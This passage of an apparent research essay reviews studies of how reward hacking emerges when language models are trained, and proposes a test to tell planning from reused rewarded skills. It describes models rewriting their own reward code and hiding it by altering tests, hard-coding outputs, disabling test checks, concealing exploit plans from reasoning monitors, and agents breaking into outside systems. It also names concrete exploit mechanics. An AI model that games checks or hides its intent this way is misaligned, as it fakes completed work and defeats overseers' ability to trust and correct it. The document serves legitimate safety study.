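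If training samples 256 responses per update, an exploit that appears once in 10,000 responses turns up after about 39 updates on average. An exploit that needs six independent behaviours in one response, each with a 1% chance, would take about four billion updates. Pretraining can make the second exploit appear sooner if the text contains code in which the behaviours occur together.

### Five repairs in one mutation

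Lehman, Jain and colleagues measured a similar advantage in evolved programs in *Evolution through Large Models* (2022). They took a short function that adds four bits and returns the remainder after division by two, and put up to five bugs in it. Four were misnamed variables, and the fifth replaced the two with a three. They then counted how often a single mutation made the function pass its tests. The random mutations usually used in genetic programming succeeded exponentially less often as bugs were added, and none of 100,000 attempts fixed all five. A language model trained on programmers' changes to code on GitHub could fix all five in one mutation.

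The model fixed four misnamed variables about as reliably as one, and its success rate dropped only when the code also had the wrong divisor, a different type of bug. Programmers who find one misnamed variable usually correct the others at the same time, so a model that has learned from their changes can make all four corrections in roughly one search step. The changes a language model can make in one step therefore depend largely on which changes people usually make together. This learning should help less with an exploit that nobody has described.

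In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), 17 models attempted 38 tasks with instructions to reach a pass mark and no suggestion that they should cheat. They exploited the scoring in 30.5% of attempts at research-pipeline tasks but in only 2.9% of attempts at tasks with more specific loopholes. The tasks they exploited most often resembled familiar scientific exploits. This offers some support for the idea that familiarity makes an exploit more likely, though the familiar loopholes may also have been easier to use.

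### Practice on easier kinds of gaming

Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) ran an early controlled test in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*. They trained a language model on a series of tasks in which it could earn reward by gaming the scoring. The tasks progressed from easy cases, such as agreeing with a user's political views, to altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. They then gave the model a task it had never trained on, where it could read and edit the code that calculated its own reward.

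By the reported counts, the trained model changed the reward in 45 of 32,768 episodes, and in 7 of those it also altered a test that might have revealed the change. A baseline model trained without the gaming tasks made no such change in 100,000 episodes. The baseline's true rate could still have been as high as about 3 in 100,000, but the trained model's rate was about 137 in 100,000, roughly 45 times that upper figure.

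Training had never rewarded a change to the reward code, because it did not include the final task. But rewards for easier kinds of gaming had made the change more likely, so they were stepping stones of a sort. In Avida, programs that evolved EQU reused instructions from simpler functions. It is less clear what Denison's model carried over. It may have been a skill, such as editing files, or a general tendency to pursue the score.

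The model tended to change the reward and alter the test in the same episode. It did both in about one in 4,700 episodes, compared with the one in 530,000 expected if altering the test had been as rare as changing the reward and independent of it. After changing the reward, the model also altered the test about one time in six.

Further training on the final task could have built on this head start. At 256 responses per update, the model would have changed its reward about once every three updates, compared with at most once every 130 updates for the baseline.

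### What prompts and training text supplied

Denison's team deliberately trained the model to game its scoring, but exploits also emerge in ordinary training on coding tasks. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), by Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, describes models that write out their reasoning before they answer. During training, these models learned to pass coding tests without doing the work, and they often stated the plan in their reasoning. When the researchers penalised such statements, the models learned to hide the plan and still exploited the tests. Nobody had planted these exploits, but pretraining text contains plenty of material about test programs. A written plan shows that the model could combine the parts of the exploit by then, but not how it had learned them.

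Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) used coding environments from the company's real training. The researchers first told the model about the exploits, either in the prompt or in artificial documents added to its training text. They wanted to know how learning to cheat would affect the model's behaviour elsewhere, so the model didn't need to find the exploits itself. The experiment therefore can't show that reinforcement learning would have found them unaided.

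*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, a later rerun by other researchers, uses the same three exploits. One makes every comparison come out as equal, another ends the program with a success code before the tests have checked anything, and the third changes the test report to "passed". Each takes little code and earns the reward at once, so for a model that already knows about an exploit, using it is a single rewarded step.

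Training text can affect how often a model cheats even if it doesn't demonstrate cheating. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* reports preliminary work at Anthropic in which Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that discussed a tendency of Claude, the company's model, to exploit rewards. Depending on the documents, the models then exploited rewards more or less often.

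Very little text may be enough to teach a model to cheat. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle: combine given numbers to reach a target. The prompt included one file with the puzzle and another with the test, and a model could earn the reward by solving the puzzle or by changing either file. When eight models went straight into reinforcement learning, two learned to cheat and the other six got better at the puzzle.

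Khalifa's team then fine-tuned the models that had not cheated on about 15,600 solutions from a stronger model, o4-mini, and repeated the reinforcement learning. About 1.2% of the solutions (fewer than 200) were cheats. They got through a filter meant to keep only successful solutions because cheating passes the test. The models still almost never cheated at the start of reinforcement learning. During training, the cheating rate peaked at 80% to 90% for two of the larger ones, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, but stayed near zero for Llama 3.1-8B.

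The source of a model's knowledge seems to have influenced which exploit it learned. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone, changed the target to match an expression it could calculate. The fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always disabled the check in the test file. This comparison covers only two models of different sizes, but it suggests that the form of an exploit can help show whether a learner copied it.

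A model that knows about a flaw won't necessarily learn to exploit it during training. For *Investigating reward hacking*, researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit laboratory, built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. They found it harder than expected to get models to learn the exploits through reinforcement learning. They suspect that their Qwen 3 models did not readily transfer a tendency to cheat from one problem to another.

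### Counting exploits before the first reward

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, counted how often a model produced exploits before it was rewarded for any of them. They trained a small model on maths problems and used a second language model to judge its answers. Such judges sometimes accept nonsense, like a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:". Before training, only 19 of the small model's 174,760 responses matched any of 14 kinds of such nonsense.

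They predict which exploit will emerge from a quantity they call exposure:

exposure = N · p · a

Here N is the number of responses per update, p is the fraction that contain the exploit, and a is the probability that the judge accepts it. With 256 responses per update, the 19 cases imply an exposure below 0.03 even if the judge accepted every one. At that rate, a run of 300 updates would contain about eight rewarded exploits. No exploit took hold in the control runs. In another run without planted exploits, the model produced five responses containing an exploit out of 76,800.

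Lyu's team therefore planted the 14 exploits in fine-tuning data at different rates. Of the 33 main runs with planted exploits, 12 developed at least one. The exploit with the highest exposure came first in all 12, while the one the judge accepted most often came first in only six. Each exploit had been rewarded between 234 and 804 times before it took hold, so one lucky success was not nearly enough.

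Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) makes the stronger claim that no exploit is too rare at the start for training to reinforce. Researchers asked a small model for stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded it for using a particular word. "Midnight" appeared in 1.56% of stories before training and in half of them after 18 updates. "Copper" started at 0.31% and took 45 updates to reach half. "Tuesday" started at 0.16% and had reached 47.7% after 100 updates, when it was still rising.

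This shows that training can amplify a rare behaviour, but the claim goes further than the evidence. The frequencies of the two rarest words match one and two occurrences in 640 samples, so they may be very imprecise. The nonsense answers in Lyu's experiment, which together were about 15 times rarer than "Tuesday", did not become common in 300 updates. In practice, a behaviour can be too rare for training to amplify. The threshold depends on how many responses are sampled during training and how many rewards are needed before the behaviour becomes common. Each of these exploits also has only one part. For a multi-step exploit, the relevant frequency is that of the complete combination, unless some of its parts earn rewards separately.

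Whether an exploit pays also depends on how well honest answers score. Lyu's training method, GRPO, samples eight answers to each problem and compares their rewards. If a fraction q of the eight get the reward, each of those receives a relative score, or advantage, of

√(7(1 − q) / 8q)

If an exploit is the only one of eight answers that the judge accepts, its advantage is about 2.5. If the judge accepts seven, including the exploit, its advantage is only about 0.35, and if the judge accepts all eight, the advantage is zero. Exploits took hold only on hard problems, where honest answers seldom succeeded.

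Prime Intellect found that exploits emerged quickly when the honest task was almost impossible, and fairly quickly when it was very easy. The difference from Lyu's experiment probably comes from the reward. In Lyu's experiment, an exploit replaced an honest answer and earned no more reward than an honest answer could. Prime Intellect added a reward for the hidden word to the score for the honest task, so including the word raised the reward of even a perfect response.

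An exploit's starting frequency doesn't determine when it will take over. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 training runs on coding problems and found that a model that cheated more often at the start could take longer to reach the point where half its responses cheated. Models reached that point sooner when more responses were sampled per problem. Runs with identical settings varied so much that the median time to reach it in five runs differed from the median in five others by an average of 24%. Exposure is therefore more useful for ranking the exploits in one set-up than for comparing different set-ups.

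| Experiment | Knowledge supplied by the researchers | Frequency before any reward for the exploit | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denison: baseline | None by training on gaming | 0 in 100,000 | No training on the final task |
| Denison: after easier gaming | Rewarded practice at other kinds of gaming | 45 in 32,768 | No training on the final task |
| Lyu and colleagues: original model | None | 19 in 174,760 | No exploit took hold in the control runs |
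| Lyu and colleagues: planted exploits | Examples in fine-tuning data | Raised deliberately | Exploits in 12 of 33 main runs |
| Prime Intellect: "Tuesday" | None | 0.16% | 47.7% after 100 updates |
| Khalifa and colleagues: direct training | Test file visible in the prompt | Not given | 2 of 8 models cheated |
| Khalifa and colleagues: after fine-tuning | 1.2% of examples cheated | Near zero | Some models cheated in most responses |

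### Accidents that earn a reward

A model can also find an exploit by accident while trying to solve a problem honestly. In EleutherAI's *reward hacking indicators*, researchers fine-tuned a model on demonstrations of exploits and tested it at intervals on different exploits. Every test prompt contained a hint about the flaw. At the first checkpoint, the model used an exploit twice in about 10,000 attempts. Four types of exploit did not appear until at least the 25th training step, and these were generally more complicated.

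The researchers searched the model's written reasoning for words such as "exploit", "cheat" and "bypass". The reasoning contained no such word for 3 of the 4 successful exploits at step 6, 35 of 56 at step 15, and 32 of 192 at step 44. The researchers describe the early exploits as apparently accidental and the later ones as more deliberate. Because they used demonstrations instead of reinforcement learning, the results show the order in which the behaviours appeared but not that reward drove the change.

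The reward in one of Deng's environments could cause such a change. The prompt mentions that a function called run_tests() will check the solution but doesn't show the function, so a model can write its own version. A response earns 0.5 points if its code compiles and another 3 if it passes either the hidden tests or the model's own.

Correct code earns 3.5 points with or without honest tests, so writing them doesn't lower the score. Wrong code usually earns 0.5, but it earns 3.5 if the model's own tests happen to miss the mistake. Training then reinforces those weak tests, even if the model had tried to write good ones, and weaker tests catch fewer mistakes. Repeating this can lead to tests that check nothing, and every earlier version can earn a reward. Deng's team did not trace this path, so it is an inference from the scoring rule.

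Their second environment shows something similar. A solution there could earn full reward by passing only the example tests in the prompt. Among incorrect solutions that did so, honest mistakes were at first much more common than clear cases of hard-coding (writing the expected outputs straight into the program), but hard-coding eventually became the more common of the two. It may also have spread from problem to problem. Deng's team fitted a simulator to the runs and estimated that rewarding hard-coding on some problems increased it on others. If so, the problems where it was rewarded played the same role as the easy layouts in hide-and-seek.

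Farquhar and colleagues also tried MONA on programming problems. A language model first wrote tests for a problem and received a reward if they were valid and correct. It then wrote a solution and received a reward for passing them. Ordinary reinforcement learning led it to write correct but very simple tests, followed by code that passed them without solving the problem. With MONA, which gave writing the tests no credit for the later reward, the model tried such strategies but did not learn them.

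Simple tests were probably rewarded even before the model learned to write bad code for them, because an honest solution also passes simple tests more often. The exploit needs two actions, but the first is already rewarded once training passes the later reward back to it. The prompt didn't explain the exploit, but it told the model to act as a bad programmer and write an incorrect solution, to leave room for improvement. Farquhar's team thinks this instruction affected exploration.

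Some stepping stones to an exploit may not show in a model's behaviour, so a researcher who saved only its answers would miss them. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) argue that before a model visibly cheats, training teaches it to judge whether an answer is correct and to predict whether the scoring will accept it. Both abilities would also help an honest model, so training could reward them long before any exploit existed.

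### Code search with a language model

Evolutionary searches now use language models to write their mutations. *Satori-SWE* (2025) explains that random edits often break software, while a language model can produce valid changes. Programs such as GenProg had to assemble a repair from small edits, but a language model can rewrite a whole function in one generation. When it does, a complete lineage shows only that the child uses an exploit its parent did not.

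In February 2025, the company Sakana AI presented the AI CUDA Engineer, which evolved faster kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. *CompoundingKernel* (2026) notes in a comparison of such systems that the AI CUDA Engineer's speedups proved to be loophole exploits. Sakana AI then made the benchmark harder to exploit and added language models to check the results. Its revised paper is titled *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025).

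A score based on speed can easily reward each step toward an exploit. If a kernel skips a tenth of its work and still passes the checker, it runs faster, and skipping another tenth speeds it up again. But a language model could also skip all the work in one rewrite. To distinguish these cases, one could give the model the last ancestor that did all its work, with the original prompt, a few thousand times and count how many rewrites contain the complete exploit. If none do, the search probably relied on intermediate versions.

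Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve works in a similar way. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) describes how the model repeatedly rewrites a block of code while a fixed checker scores the result. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) applies the system to a range of mathematical problems. It calls the choice of verifier critical and stresses that the verifier has to steer the search away from unwanted results.

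Suppose a verifier is meant to confirm that a curve never falls below zero, but checks it at only 1,000 points. A curve that dips slightly below zero between two of those points passes, and if deeper dips improve the score, the search can deepen them a little at a time. Each step is then rewarded, however clever the final curve looks. A model that already knows about this weakness could also write such a curve immediately.

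The prompts matter as much as the verifier. In the mathematical work, expert advice in the prompt almost always led to much better results. Judging an exploit from such a system requires the prompts as well as its ancestors, because a hint may have supplied a part that seems to have come from the search.

Language models don't always search more widely than random mutation does. In a search described in *Mutation Without Variation* (2026), a model repeatedly rewrote programs and ended up alternating between two of them. A model may cross a fitness valley in one jump if the program on the other side resembles code it has seen. Otherwise, it may keep returning to familiar programs.

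### Search within a single run

A language model can also search for an exploit within one run, while its parameters stay the same. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), models played ten games of Wordle in a row and could remember the earlier ones. They often needed several games to discover a way to see the hidden answer, but once they had used it, they almost always used it again. Saved copies of the parameters would not show this shift from honest to dishonest play, so an investigator also needs the model's record of what it had tried.

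Longer tasks leave more room for this. *BenchShield* (2026) finds exploits in 314 of 456 runs by AI agents, usually after a period of legitimate work. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI and the evaluation organisation METR described the attack in reports that August. According to METR, the agents seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the evaluation scored them.

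In such runs, an agent can take unrewarded actions because it expects them to be useful later. It can also try something else after an action fails, without waiting for a parameter update.

### Planning, or parts that earlier training rewarded

One explanation for these cases is that the models planned their exploits. A model that can work out what a test checks and how to satisfy it does not need a reward for each part of an exploit. The written plans in Baker's 2025 study support this explanation, as do the task-specific loopholes that models exploited in 2.9% of attempts, if no text had already described those loopholes.

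Alternatively, every part of the exploit may have been rewarded before. Pretraining scores a model on every word it predicts, so learning how test scripts, exit codes and file edits work improves its score long before any exploit is possible. Reinforcement learning on ordinary programming then rewards it for reading error messages and making tests pass. An exploit can combine these skills, as box surfing used ramp climbing.

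Several comparisons show that earlier training affects how models behave. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, cites exploit rates of 0.6% for the model DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for a related model with additional reinforcement learning, and treats the gap as suggestive. In *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a model followed a hint about the reward more often late in reinforcement learning than it did earlier. These results fit Denison's, but they don't rule out the first explanation, because more training could also have made the models better at planning.

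Earlier training is better supported than planning as an explanation for the exploits that researchers have measured. Most of these exploits are short, many appear occasionally before any reward, and small changes to the training text can determine whether they become established. Planning probably matters more in long runs, where an agent has to adapt familiar actions to a system it has not seen before.

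A sharper test would use an invented programming tool with a flaw that no existing text describes. Researchers could give it to a model with only pretraining and to a copy that has also had reinforcement learning on honest coding tasks, and count complete exploits before rewarding any. They could then repeat the count without letting the models reason before they answer. If the exploits disappeared without reasoning, the models had relied heavily on planning to produce them. If only the copy with additional training produced exploits, its earlier rewards had taught it something that pretraining had not. Outside researchers can try this on open models, but they rarely know which tasks were rewarded in the earlier training of the most capable commercial ones.
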